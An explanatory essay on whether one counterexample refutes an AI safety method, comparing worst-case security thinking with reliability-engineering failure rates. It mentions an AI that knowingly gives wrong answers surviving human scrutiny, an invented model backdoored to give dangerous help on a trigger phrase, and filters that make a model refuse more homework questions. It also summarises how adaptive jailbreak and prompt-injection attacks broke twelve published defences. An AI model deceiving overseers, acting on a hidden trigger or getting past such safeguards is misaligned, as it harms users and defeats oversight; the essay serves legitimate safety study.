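# Does one counterexample refute an AI safety method? Worst-case and failure-rate readings

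## What a safety method claims and what one counterexample shows

A safety method is a technique, test or safeguard that an AI developer offers as a reason to believe that a system will not cause a given harm. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, and testing a model before release. All of these methods sometimes fail. A counterexample is a documented case in which a safety method failed to do what its developer claimed, and people who assess AI systems disagree about how much a single counterexample proves.

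On the worst-case reading, which comes from computer security, one successful attack or one deliberately built failure refutes the method. Its proponents must then repair it or make a weaker claim about it.

On the failure-rate (or average-case) reading, a counterexample matters to the extent that it changes the estimated frequency of failure in realistic use. This reading comes from reliability engineering, which usually measures the failure probability per demand, or the chance that a system fails on one occasion when someone needs it.

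Some of the disagreement disappears once the claim itself is on the table, because owners attach quite different claims to the same method.

### One filter, three claims

Take an invented case. A company runs a chat model whose training data cover a good deal of chemistry, and it adds a filter that should stop the model from giving dangerous help. The filter blocks thousands of dangerous requests. Then one request, in a disguised wording, gets through, and the model answers it in full. Such a wording is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Before this happened, the company might have told its customers any of three things:

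- No request in a stated set gets through (the no-exceptions claim).
- Fewer than a stated share of requests get through (the rate claim).
- Nobody with a stated budget of money, time and skill gets a request through (the budget claim).

The no-exceptions claim is universal, and in logic one genuine counterexample is enough to falsify a universal statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. But Popper allowed that bias or measurement error can produce an observation that only looks like a refutation, so researchers must first agree to accept the observation. For the filter, someone has to decide that the answer really gave dangerous help and wasn't just confused but confident. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the standard of success that testers care about from the judge that applies it in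 a test (a person, a word-matching program or another model), and they warn that the judge is often a poor substitute for the standard.

To refute the claim, the request must also belong to the set the claim covers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) discuss image classifiers whose designers claim resistance to changes up to a certain size, on a certain measure of distance. They consider an attack that succeeds on another measure useful research, but it does not break the defence, because nobody claimed the defence would withstand it. If the company's set contained only single messages and the failure took a conversation of forty turns, the failure does not refute the no-exceptions claim, though customers may still think less of the filter.

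The same prompt may "get through" and bring dangerous help one time but be refused the next, because a language model picks its words partly by chance. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore treat the harmfulness of a fixed prompt as a probability, which training makes small but rarely reduces to exactly zero. They sampled answers to a single prompt at two values of the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is, and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Plain sampling is a slow way to estimate such small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a faster method, which draws answers from an unsafe version of the model and reweights them to fit the real one. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

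So a company that promises no exceptions has probably made a false promise, even before anyone tests it. A more careful company would promise that no request in the set gets through with a probability above a stated figure. One request getting through once does not automatically refute that promise. A failure can also be real even if nobody can reproduce it. If a prompt gets through once in 10,000 tries on average, an investigator who retries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it get through.

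If the claim is about a failure rate, one counterexample changes the estimate of that rate. Suppose the company had drawn 1,000 dangerous requests at random from its traffic and none had got through. Its estimate of the failure rate would be zero. If one had got through instead, the estimate would be 0.1%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method that Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models, gives a range for the true rate. At 95% confidence, the one failure raises the upper limit from about 0.37% to about 0.56%, so the data still support a promise of "fewer than 1%". A thousand samples could not have supported a promise of "fewer than 0.01%", but the one failure does not refute that promise either, because the lower limit is only about 0.0025%.

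This arithmetic works only if the failure turned up in a random sample. If a tester searched for the disguised wording, the result shows that failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. A low failure rate can also mean many failures if there are enough requests. At a billion requests a day, a rate of one in ten million is a hundred failures a day.

Testers who search for attacks usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attackers' attempts, not of users' requests, that get past a defence under a stated test. This rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. An attack that works on 1% of independent tries has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. A tester who scores each try separately and one who counts an attack as successful if any of 100 tries works can therefore publish very different rates for the same filter. This is one reason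 Chouldechova and colleagues distrust many published comparisons.

Whether a failure refutes a budget claim depends on the resources needed to cause it. The clearest version of this idea comes from cryptography. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) rate an encryption scheme by the largest advantage over guessing that any adversary can gain within stated limits on computing time, number of queries and amount of data. An attack that exceeds those limits does not change the rating. Because the rating is a probability, this type of claim also allows an attacker within the limits some chance of succeeding by luck.

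For the filter, the company could borrow a limit from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which considers a "novice actor" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The budget claim is false if a hobbyist found the disguised wording in an afternoon, but it stands if a team of professionals found it after four months of paid work. It would perhaps not stand for long, because once the team publishes the wording, the next person has only the cost of copying it. That lower cost does the most damage when the wording is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour rather than a single answer.

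### Maximum, expected and quantile loss

The claims so far treat failure as yes-or-no, but failures also differ in how much harm they do. Three standard measures account for this. In these measures, x is a request, p(x) is its share of the traffic, and L(x) is the loss, meaning the harm that results when x arrives.

- Maximum loss: the largest L(x) over all requests x.
- Expected loss: the sum of p(x) × L(x) over all requests x.
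- Quantile loss at level ε: the smallest number u such that requests with L(x) greater than u make up no more than a fraction ε of the traffic.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses the quantile loss, under the name "ρ-essential supremum", as a compromise between the other two. This loss works like a maximum that may ignore a small, stated fraction of cases.

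This simplified example of the company's traffic uses an invented scale of loss. Before the discovery, the company assumed that the filter caught every disguised request.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Loss, as assumed before | Loss, as known after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chemistry question | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Safety question, answered in slightly too much detail | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt dangerous request, answered in fragments | 1.5% | 5 | 5 |
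| Disguised dangerous request | 0.5% | 0 | 100 |

After the discovery, the maximum loss is 100. The expected loss is 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.015 × 5 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.655. The quantile loss at ε = 1% is 5, because requests with a loss above 5 make up 0.5% of the traffic, which is within the allowance, while requests with a loss above 1 make up 2%, which exceeds it. The same steps applied to the earlier column give the values for comparison.

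| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | 5 | 100 |
| Expected loss | 0.155 | 0.655 |
| Quantile loss, ε = 1% | 5 | 5 |
| Quantile loss, ε = 0.1% | 5 | 100 |

One disguised wording multiplies the maximum by twenty and the expected loss by a little over four, but leaves the quantile loss at 1% unchanged. If disguised requests were much rarer, say one in a million, the maximum would still rise to 100, but the expected loss would rise by only 0.0001.

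If the loss is 1 when a dangerous request gets through and 0 otherwise, the no-exceptions claim means that the maximum loss over the stated set is zero. The rate claim sets an upper limit on the expected loss. The budget claim also concerns the maximum loss, but only over requests that someone with that budget could find. Neither the expected loss nor the quantile loss can exceed the maximum, so an upper limit on the maximum also applies to both, but a low expected loss does not guarantee a low maximum.

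The average is also easier to estimate than the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that no comparable shortcut exists for the worst case. A search can show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst result found so far, but it can't rule out something worse without checking every case.

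"Worst-case" figures in machine-learning papers often combine a worst case with an average. The measure Carlini and colleagues give finds the most damaging small change to each ordinary input, then averages the results over all the inputs. One vulnerable image among ten thousand barely changes that average, even though the worst change was sought for every image.

### Threat models and safety cases

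All of this assumes that the company wrote down whom it was defending against. A threat model states who might cause the failure, what they want, and what they know and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim about a defence is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the model itself. The filter's threat model would cover what kind of help the attacker wants, how many accounts and hours they have, and how much they know about the filter. By firm convention, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and they rely only on the secrecy of something small and replaceable, such as a key. Chouldechova and colleagues would add a distribution over the harmful requests that attackers make, because without one it is unclear what an attack success rate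 estimates.

A safety case uses such claims in an actual decision. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which limits the case to "a given application in a given operating environment". The British nuclear industry formally adopted the format in 1965.

Clymer and colleagues work through an example for a hypothetical AI developer in which one form of claim supports another. The main claim is about expected loss. With the safeguards in place, the large-scale harm that the assistant is expected to add does not exceed some threshold. The supporting evidence is about attackers' budgets, measured in time. The developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards on a set of dangerous requests, and plots how many requests each member fulfilled against the time they spent.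 To estimate expected harm, the developer adds time for the accounts that an attacker would lose to bans, then combines the curves with an estimate of how long novices would persist before giving up.

In a safety case of this design, a new jailbreak bears on particular assumptions that support the top claim, not directly on the claim itself. One is that red-team members are, on average, more competent than the novices they stand in for. If a hobbyist finds in an afternoon what the red team missed in weeks, that assumption looks doubtful, though one gifted hobbyist cannot refute a claim about averages. Another is that the developer can correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold. This assumption survives a jailbreak that the developer patches the next day, but not one that stays open for half a year.

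### Accidents, adaptive attacks and constructed failures

Counterexamples also differ in how they arise. The filter might fail by accident, as when a student phrases a homework question clumsily, the filter classes it as harmless, and the answer contains something the company wanted to keep back. Or it might fail under an adaptive attack, which someone designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, since existing attacks were shaped by earlier defences and may well miss the weak spot of a new one.

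A constructed failure is one that researchers build deliberately. For example, they might train a chemistry model to behave normally until a chosen phrase appears, then give dangerous help in a form that the filter passes. This shows that such a model can exist and that the filter would miss it, but not whether ordinary training ever produces one.

These failures can also be divided into strategic and non-strategic ones. A failure is strategic if a person or the model itself chooses when or under what conditions it occurs in response to the safety method, as in the adaptive attack. It is non-strategic if its conditions arise without regard to the method, as in the student's accident. A constructed failure can imitate either.

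Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, draw a similar line when they sort risks by which actor, if any, is the adversary. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. Mistakes have no adversary, as when a system running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They set aside structural risks, in which no single system is at fault. Their line differs slightly from the strategic one because they use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias instilled by training, and a model with such a bias need not be choosing when to act on it.

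A deliberate attacker changes the calculation by changing how often disguised requests arrive. The expected loss of 0.655 assumed that they make up 0.5% of traffic, which may be reasonable if the failure was triggered by accident. But an attacker who has found a wording that works will use it again. If disguised requests rise to 5% of traffic and displace ordinary questions, the expected loss rises from 0.655 to 5.155 and the quantile loss at 1% rises from 5 to 100. For an attacker who sends only disguised requests, the expected loss equals the maximum loss.

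## The case for treating one successful attack as a refutation

In computer security, the attacker who sends nothing but disguised requests is the normal case. The worst-case reading grew out of a habit of thought that people who deal with such attackers call the security mindset. Its best-known description is *The Security Mindset*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008). One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, which customers are meant to paint on their valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. The liquid would work as advertised in both cases. He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how someone could make them fail, and he finds the security mindset much harder to teach than any technical subject.

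Several readers objected in comments on the essay that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, agreed but said that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security people study failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose. He added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because natural failures can be orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, which is roughly the failure-rate reading.

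Ross Anderson and Roger Needham had already illustrated the distinction in their 1995 essay *Programming Satan's Computer*. The essay is about cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which computers prove their identity or agree on a key over a network that an enemy may control. Most programmers have to cope with a machine that goes wrong at random, but a protocol designer has to cope with one that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. This is hard even when the protocol is short. Needham and Michael Schroeder published a short authentication protocol in 1978, and Gavin Lowe published an attack on it in 1995.

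Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, applied the idea to AI in two dialogues in 2017. In the first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a character argues that optimisation matters more than the presence of an adversary. Accidents push a system into strange states only occasionally, but a process that systematically selects for strange states can search through possibilities the designer never imagined. Blocking the attacks one can think of, which is the "ordinary paranoia" of the title, does little against such a process. In the second, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the security-minded character thinks a careless project's odds are so poor that she sees no point in helping it with small improvements.

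Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives a reason for strictness that does not apply to most software. Science usually allows unlimited retries, he writes, but the alignment of a very powerful AI has to succeed on "the first critical try". His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates this view and compares the problem with computer security, space probes and nuclear reactors. If they are right, developers should treat a break found in testing as a refutation because they may not survive to learn from a later one. This argument applies only if the later failure would be irreversible. Most jailbreaks of today's chat models do not cause irreversible failures, so the case for treating them as refutations has to rest on other arguments.

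### The attacker needs only one hole

An attacker needs to find only one hole, so a defender has to close them all. Anderson (2001) illustrates this with a numerical example in *Why Information Security is Hard*. He supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which surfaces on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours a year.

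After t hours, the chance that a tester has found a particular bug is 1 − e^(−t/1,000,000,000). The expected number of bugs found is a million times that chance.

| | Paddy, 1 year | Brian, 1 year | Brian, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing | 1,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
| Chance of having met a particular bug | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Expected number of bugs found | 1 | about 10,000 | about 95,000 |

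Anderson writes that after one year Brian has found 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of knowing Paddy's bug, but his inputs give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes his argument stronger. Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and still has a 99% chance of not knowing the one bug Paddy has found. After ten years Paddy has about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian knows all ten is about one in 16 billion. Brian would need nearly 14 billion hours, or about 1,400 years, to reduce the expected number of undiscovered bugs to one.

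Anderson considers three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. First, if only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 helpers to find one a year, but their 100,000 hours are still only a hundredth of Brian's. Second, one repair might remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) eliminates a common type of memory error. If that class made up half the bugs, Paddy would have to wait two years instead of one. Third, the designers could make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Security researchers had understood this since the early 1970s, but Anderson didn't expect such a small core soon, because it makes work harder for the developers a software company needs to attract.

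The calculation depends on there being many bugs that are all equally hard to find. Real bugs vary in difficulty, and both sides will tend to find the easy ones first. The first bug Paddy finds is therefore quite likely to be one Brian has already fixed, which makes Brian's work more effective than the table suggests.

How much one break matters for the chemistry filter depends on how many disguised wordings would work and how often different searchers would find the same ones. If a million wordings work, repairing one barely changes the next attacker's prospects, whereas if only three work, it removes a third of the problem. One break cannot establish how many work, though the effort it took gives a hint. The argument for the worst-case reading is partly an argument about frequencies, since a break is alarming when it is probably one of many.

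### What random testing misses

Security researchers also defend adversarial testing for systems that nobody may ever want to attack, because random testing can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost always look like one that never fails. The tester would need about three billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

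Someone who searches for a failure may find it much sooner than it would occur by chance. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and can't, this is strong evidence that no unforeseen accident will either. They would apply this reasoning to the vision system of a self-driving car, although they doubt that many real criminals have a financial motive to attack one.

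The inference is much weaker in the other direction. A successful search shows that a bad input exists, but the car may never encounter it on the road. How reassuring an unsuccessful search is depends on the searcher's skill, which is why Carlini and colleagues tell the designers of a defence to try as hard as possible to break it themselves.

In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley starts from an asymmetry in the evidence. Breaking a system shows that it is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. A successful attack can therefore refute the claim that a safeguard is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary, because that would take a system that lacks the safeguard and is known to be secure. Herley worries that security advice can then only accumulate, since every new attack is an argument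 for adding a measure and no observation is an argument for dropping one.

Suppose the chemistry company adds a second filter after the first jailbreak and a third after the next. The model starts refusing more and more of students' homework questions. An engineer proposes removing the second filter, but when a colleague asks for proof that this would be safe, there is none.

Herley's objection doesn't affect the core of the worst-case reading, which is that the company said its filter was enough and someone showed that it wasn't. The objection undermines a claim that often follows, that the system is unsafe without some further measure, such as a second filter. The company can test such a claim only if the claim is about a particular kind of attacker. It could pay two comparable red teams to attack the model, one with the second filter and one without. If both teams need about the same time,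 the second filter probably adds little protection against attackers like them. That would give the company evidence for removing the filter, though it would not prove the model secure.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The argument with the most direct evidence from language models is that one break predicts others. If defences repeatedly look strong in their designers' tests and then collapse under serious attack, a good test result is weak evidence that a defence works, and a break is to be expected. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported this pattern for twelve published defences. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the paper, which later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

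Some of the twelve defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider plants text in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The designers had usually tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the particular defence.

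For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it. They used three kinds of automated attack, which revise their attempts based on how the defence responds, and gave them a large computing budget. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. As far as possible, they used each original paper's test, and they checked successes manually because the models that usually do the scoring can be fooled.

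| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions keep the model to its task or tell it to refuse | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% and 98%, with two kinds of attack |
| Training on known attacks | The model learns from examples of attacks to resist them | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
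| Filtering | A separate model flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret checks | A hidden test reveals whether planted text has changed the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Success rates were much lower in the fixed tests. On a standard set of old attacks, they were as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2% on the same set, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against that defense.

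These percentages are of little use for judging ordinary use. The attackers had ample computing power, and the automated attack on the filters had access to the filter's confidence in each verdict, which a customer of a commercial service would not normally see. The contest partly addresses this objection, because its participants had only limited information and still succeeded in every scenario they attempted. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. But the 100% counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so it is a suitable measure of whether a determined crowd will get in but not of how often a typical attacker will.

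Breaking all twelve defences does not show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve to cover a wide range of techniques, not at random. Even for a random sample, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate would run from about 74% to 100%, so roughly a quarter of all defences might still have held. Stronger evidence that defences generally fail comes from the past decade, in which researchers have repeatedly broken published defences for image classifiers in much the same way, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks.

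A successful attack can also predict failure against other attackers. Carlini and colleagues consider it almost certain that an image classifier that fails against small, strictly limited changes will also fail under more realistic conditions, where attackers have more freedom. But a classifier that withstands those small changes may still fail against other attacks.

### Is machine learning like computer security?

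Much of this case rests on a comparison between machine learning and computer security. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, rejects that comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to an interview in which Yudkowsky set out his pessimism. Pope argues that machine learning isn't much like computer security, so intuitions from security are a poor guide to it. He also thinks that human values form in a fairly simple way, on principles not very different from those of present-day deep learning. If so, giving an AI system decent values may be an ordinary training problem, and a single flaw need not cause the whole effort to fail.

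Nasr and colleagues write that testing a language model's defences has more in common with computer security than with earlier research on image classifiers. Programs that needed little computation usually found better attacks on image classifiers than any human could. But as of 2025, inventive people still did better than programs against the language-model defences the paper studied, as they do in the rest of security.

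The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nasr and colleagues studied people who attack a finished product. Pope is mainly concerned with what training produces, and training does not hunt for gaps in the developer's safeguards as a burglar does. If a rare and dangerous kind of model could in principle emerge from training, it matters how often it does emerge, and the mere possibility refutes little. His objection therefore has real force against someone who treats every conceivable bad model as a refutation of a training method. It has hardly any against the evidence that filters fail when people attack them. (A trained model that works against its own safeguards would be a different matter again.)

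### A standard that every method fails

If all twelve defences fail, the test cannot rank them, so it gives a company that must install one soon no basis for choosing.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their figures across defences, since the tests differed, and say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON, but these counts mean little without the number of attempts on each defence. After breaking all four filters, Nasr and colleagues still call filters a useful, if limited, part of a larger defence, because filters are easy to install and stop some unskilled attackers. That judgement depends on how often filters work and against whom, which the worst-case reading alone cannot show.

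A defender of the worst-case reading can answer that it is meant to stop a company from telling customers that a filter is robust when it isn't, not to rank filters. To choose between two broken filters, the company can measure the resources needed to break each one. The question then becomes what resources an attacker has. The position of Nasr and colleagues is compatible with this. They argue that a defence which falls to a cluster of processors running for a day is not secure in the way cryptography is, where an attack would need more computation than anybody has. Such a defence may still stop a novice with a laptop.

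A more radical complaint is that the standard cannot be met. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes it in forum comments, some of them collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*. One concerns the min-max solution, the design whose worst case is least bad. Steinhardt points out that people want an acceptable design, and that in most cases the least bad worst case will still be unacceptable. David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, agreed and added that finding the best design for the worst case is usually easier than finding the best one for the average case, but finding one that is good enough in the worst case is necessarily harder, and in machine learning it is typically impossible.

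In the same 2021 discussion, Steinhardt, whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, said he expected most such assumptions to make AI alignment impossible. He had more hope for assumptions grounded in experiments, and thought many of these assumptions would hold all the way to human-level AI. He also expected that nobody could make a language model fully resistant to attack with the techniques then available, and the results of 2025 suggest that he was right about the defences of the next few years.

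The worst-case standard may still be useful. Steinhardt himself supported a project to build such a resistant model because he thought the researchers would learn interesting things even if it failed. Whether a system can meet the standard depends on what the standard requires. No learning system can make correct predictions in every conceivable world. "Never deliberately harms its user" is a much weaker requirement, and may be achievable even under pessimistic assumptions, although nobody has shown that it is. A developer who can't meet even that requirement should make a weaker claim, such as that the system resists attackers with a limited budget.

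### Claim, implementation or approach

People often say that a method "is broken" after an attack succeeds. They may mean that the attack disproved the developer's claim, defeated the particular version the developer built, or refuted the whole idea behind the method. These conclusions differ greatly in seriousness.

A successful attack can refute a security claim without refuting the approach behind it. Lowe's 1995 attack refuted the claim that the Needham–Schroeder protocol let two computers be sure of each other's identity, and it showed that the protocol was unsafe as published. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding a name to one of the messages. The general approach of using public-key cryptography to prove identity survived and is now used all over the internet.

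The quickest way to find out whether a successful attack exposes a flaw in the method itself, rather than just its implementation, is to fix the fault and let the attackers try again with full knowledge of the fix. If a similar attack works, and other teams' versions of the same idea fail for the same reason, the idea itself is probably at fault. Knowing the cause strengthens the case considerably, because researchers can then predict how versions that nobody has built yet would fare.

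By this standard, some of the twelve breaks count more than others against the ideas behind the defences. The evidence against the prompting defences is especially strong. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences, so the extra instructions seem to have added almost nothing against a capable attacker. MELON relies on attackers not knowing its hidden test, and knowing the method raised their success rate from 76% to 95%. A designer might find a better secret, but 76% is already a poor result against attackers who didn't know the method.

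Training on known attacks is the most instructive case. All three defences of this type failed, and Nasr and colleagues suggest that, as with image classifiers, a model trained on a fixed list of attacks does not learn to resist new ones. Image classifiers did gain meaningful protection from a form of training that searched for new attacks against the model throughout, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. The failures are therefore strong evidence against training on a fixed list, but much weaker evidence against using training to make models resistant.

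Filters are harder to judge. PIGuard resisted attacks somewhat better than the other three filters, although it is built in much the same way as two of them, which suggests that a filter's details affect how often it fails. But Nasr and colleagues got past several filters used together, so developers have little reason to be confident that adding more filters will fix the approach.

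## The case for failure rates, and how far one failure moves them

Two filters that a skilled attacker can break may still fail at very different rates in ordinary use, and a company choosing between them needs to know those rates. Reliability engineers already certify systems that they expect to fail sometimes. They set a maximum failure rate, then look for evidence that the system stays below it.

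Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the right measure depends on what the system is for. For an aircraft's flight controls, it might be the number of failures per flight. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, it is the probability of failure per demand, because the system has to act only when something else has gone wrong. The chemistry filter is more like the shutdown system, and each dangerous request is a demand on it.

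The tolerable failure rate depends on how bad a failure would be and how many chances it has to happen. An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that even if the equipment meets this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An accident would therefore not prove that the equipment had failed to meet the requirement.

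British nuclear inspectors instead limited how reliable engineers could claim software was. Under their draft guidance of 1991, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety system. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. But in experiments with programs written by separate teams, the gain was much smaller than independence would imply, partly because an input that makes one program fail is often hard for the other too. A company that puts a second filter behind the first should also expect a smaller gain than independence would imply.

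A computer program can be given a failure probability because its failures look random from outside. Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, concede in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out and that a program is either correct or incorrect. But the program receives a changing stream of inputs, and nobody can predict when one will arrive that it gets wrong.

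In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe practitioners they respect who consider it infeasible to estimate failure probabilities for design faults. These practitioners fear that people who try will fool themselves, and would rather have better development methods. Littlewood and Strigini reply that nobody can say which methods are better without estimating how often the resulting systems will cause accidents.

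### How much testing can show

Suppose an aircraft system must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers need to see at least one failure to measure the rate. Butler and Finelli calculate that they should expect to wait 1.14 million years for it with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system.

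The wait is much shorter for a system that is rarely needed and quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement takes only 16 days. A chat filter is also quick to test, but a popular one handles so many requests that the tolerable probability of failure on each may be tiny.

A test without failures is weak evidence that a program will run much longer without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. To reach a 50% chance of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer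 must start out more or less believing that the program can run that long.

Repairing faults as they appear helps, but with diminishing returns. In tests of one military-style command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs remove faults that would rarely have caused failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

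By 2011, faster computers allowed much longer simulated tests, and Littlewood and Strigini had begun to worry more about whether the test equipment would detect a failure. They also denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

### One failure in 3,000 trials

Within those limits, a random sample can put an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the chemistry company draws 3,000 dangerous requests at random from its traffic and the filter stops them all. If the filter fails with probability p on each request, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so at 95% confidence the failure probability is below about 0.10%. That limit is one-sided, and the upper end of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.12%.

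With one failure, the company has to count both ways of doing at least as well as the filter did, which are no failures and exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 4.74/n, or about 0.16% for 3,000 trials. The limit returns to 0.10% if the company extends the test to about 4,750 trials and sees no more failures.

| Failures seen | Upper limit after 3,000 trials | Trials needed for a limit of 0.10% |
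|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.26% | about 7,750 |
| 10 | 0.57% | about 17,000 |

If the company claimed a rate below 0.10%, it needs 1,750 more trials without a failure to support that claim after the counterexample. It should decide before testing starts whether to allow such an extension. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.10% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the company adds 1,750 trials whenever it sees exactly one failure, this filter's total chance of passing rises to about 7.6%.

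In practice the company would repair the filter and might then want to restart the count from zero. That would be lenient, because a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a stricter rule that Bev Littlewood and David Wright proposed in 1997. The assessor keeps the failure and the earlier successes in the count and gives no credit for the repair. In one example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. That takes 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total with one. If the failure comes on demand 1,000, restarting the count would require 4,602 more demands, while the stricter rule would require 8,229.

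### Software that might have no faults

One failure reduces trust in a system far more when people trusted it because they thought it might have no faults. A fault here means a flaw that could cause the kind of failure in question, so a spelling mistake in an error message doesn't count. Thinking a system might have none may be reasonable for very simple software that engineers have checked thoroughly, perhaps with a mathematical proof.

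Arguing that a system has no faults is also convenient, because the argument works for any number of demands. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, imagine a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. An assessor who wants to be 90% sure that it will never fail could try to show that its failure probability per demand is at most one in 100,000. Alternatively, the assessor could show that it has a 90% probability of having no faults.

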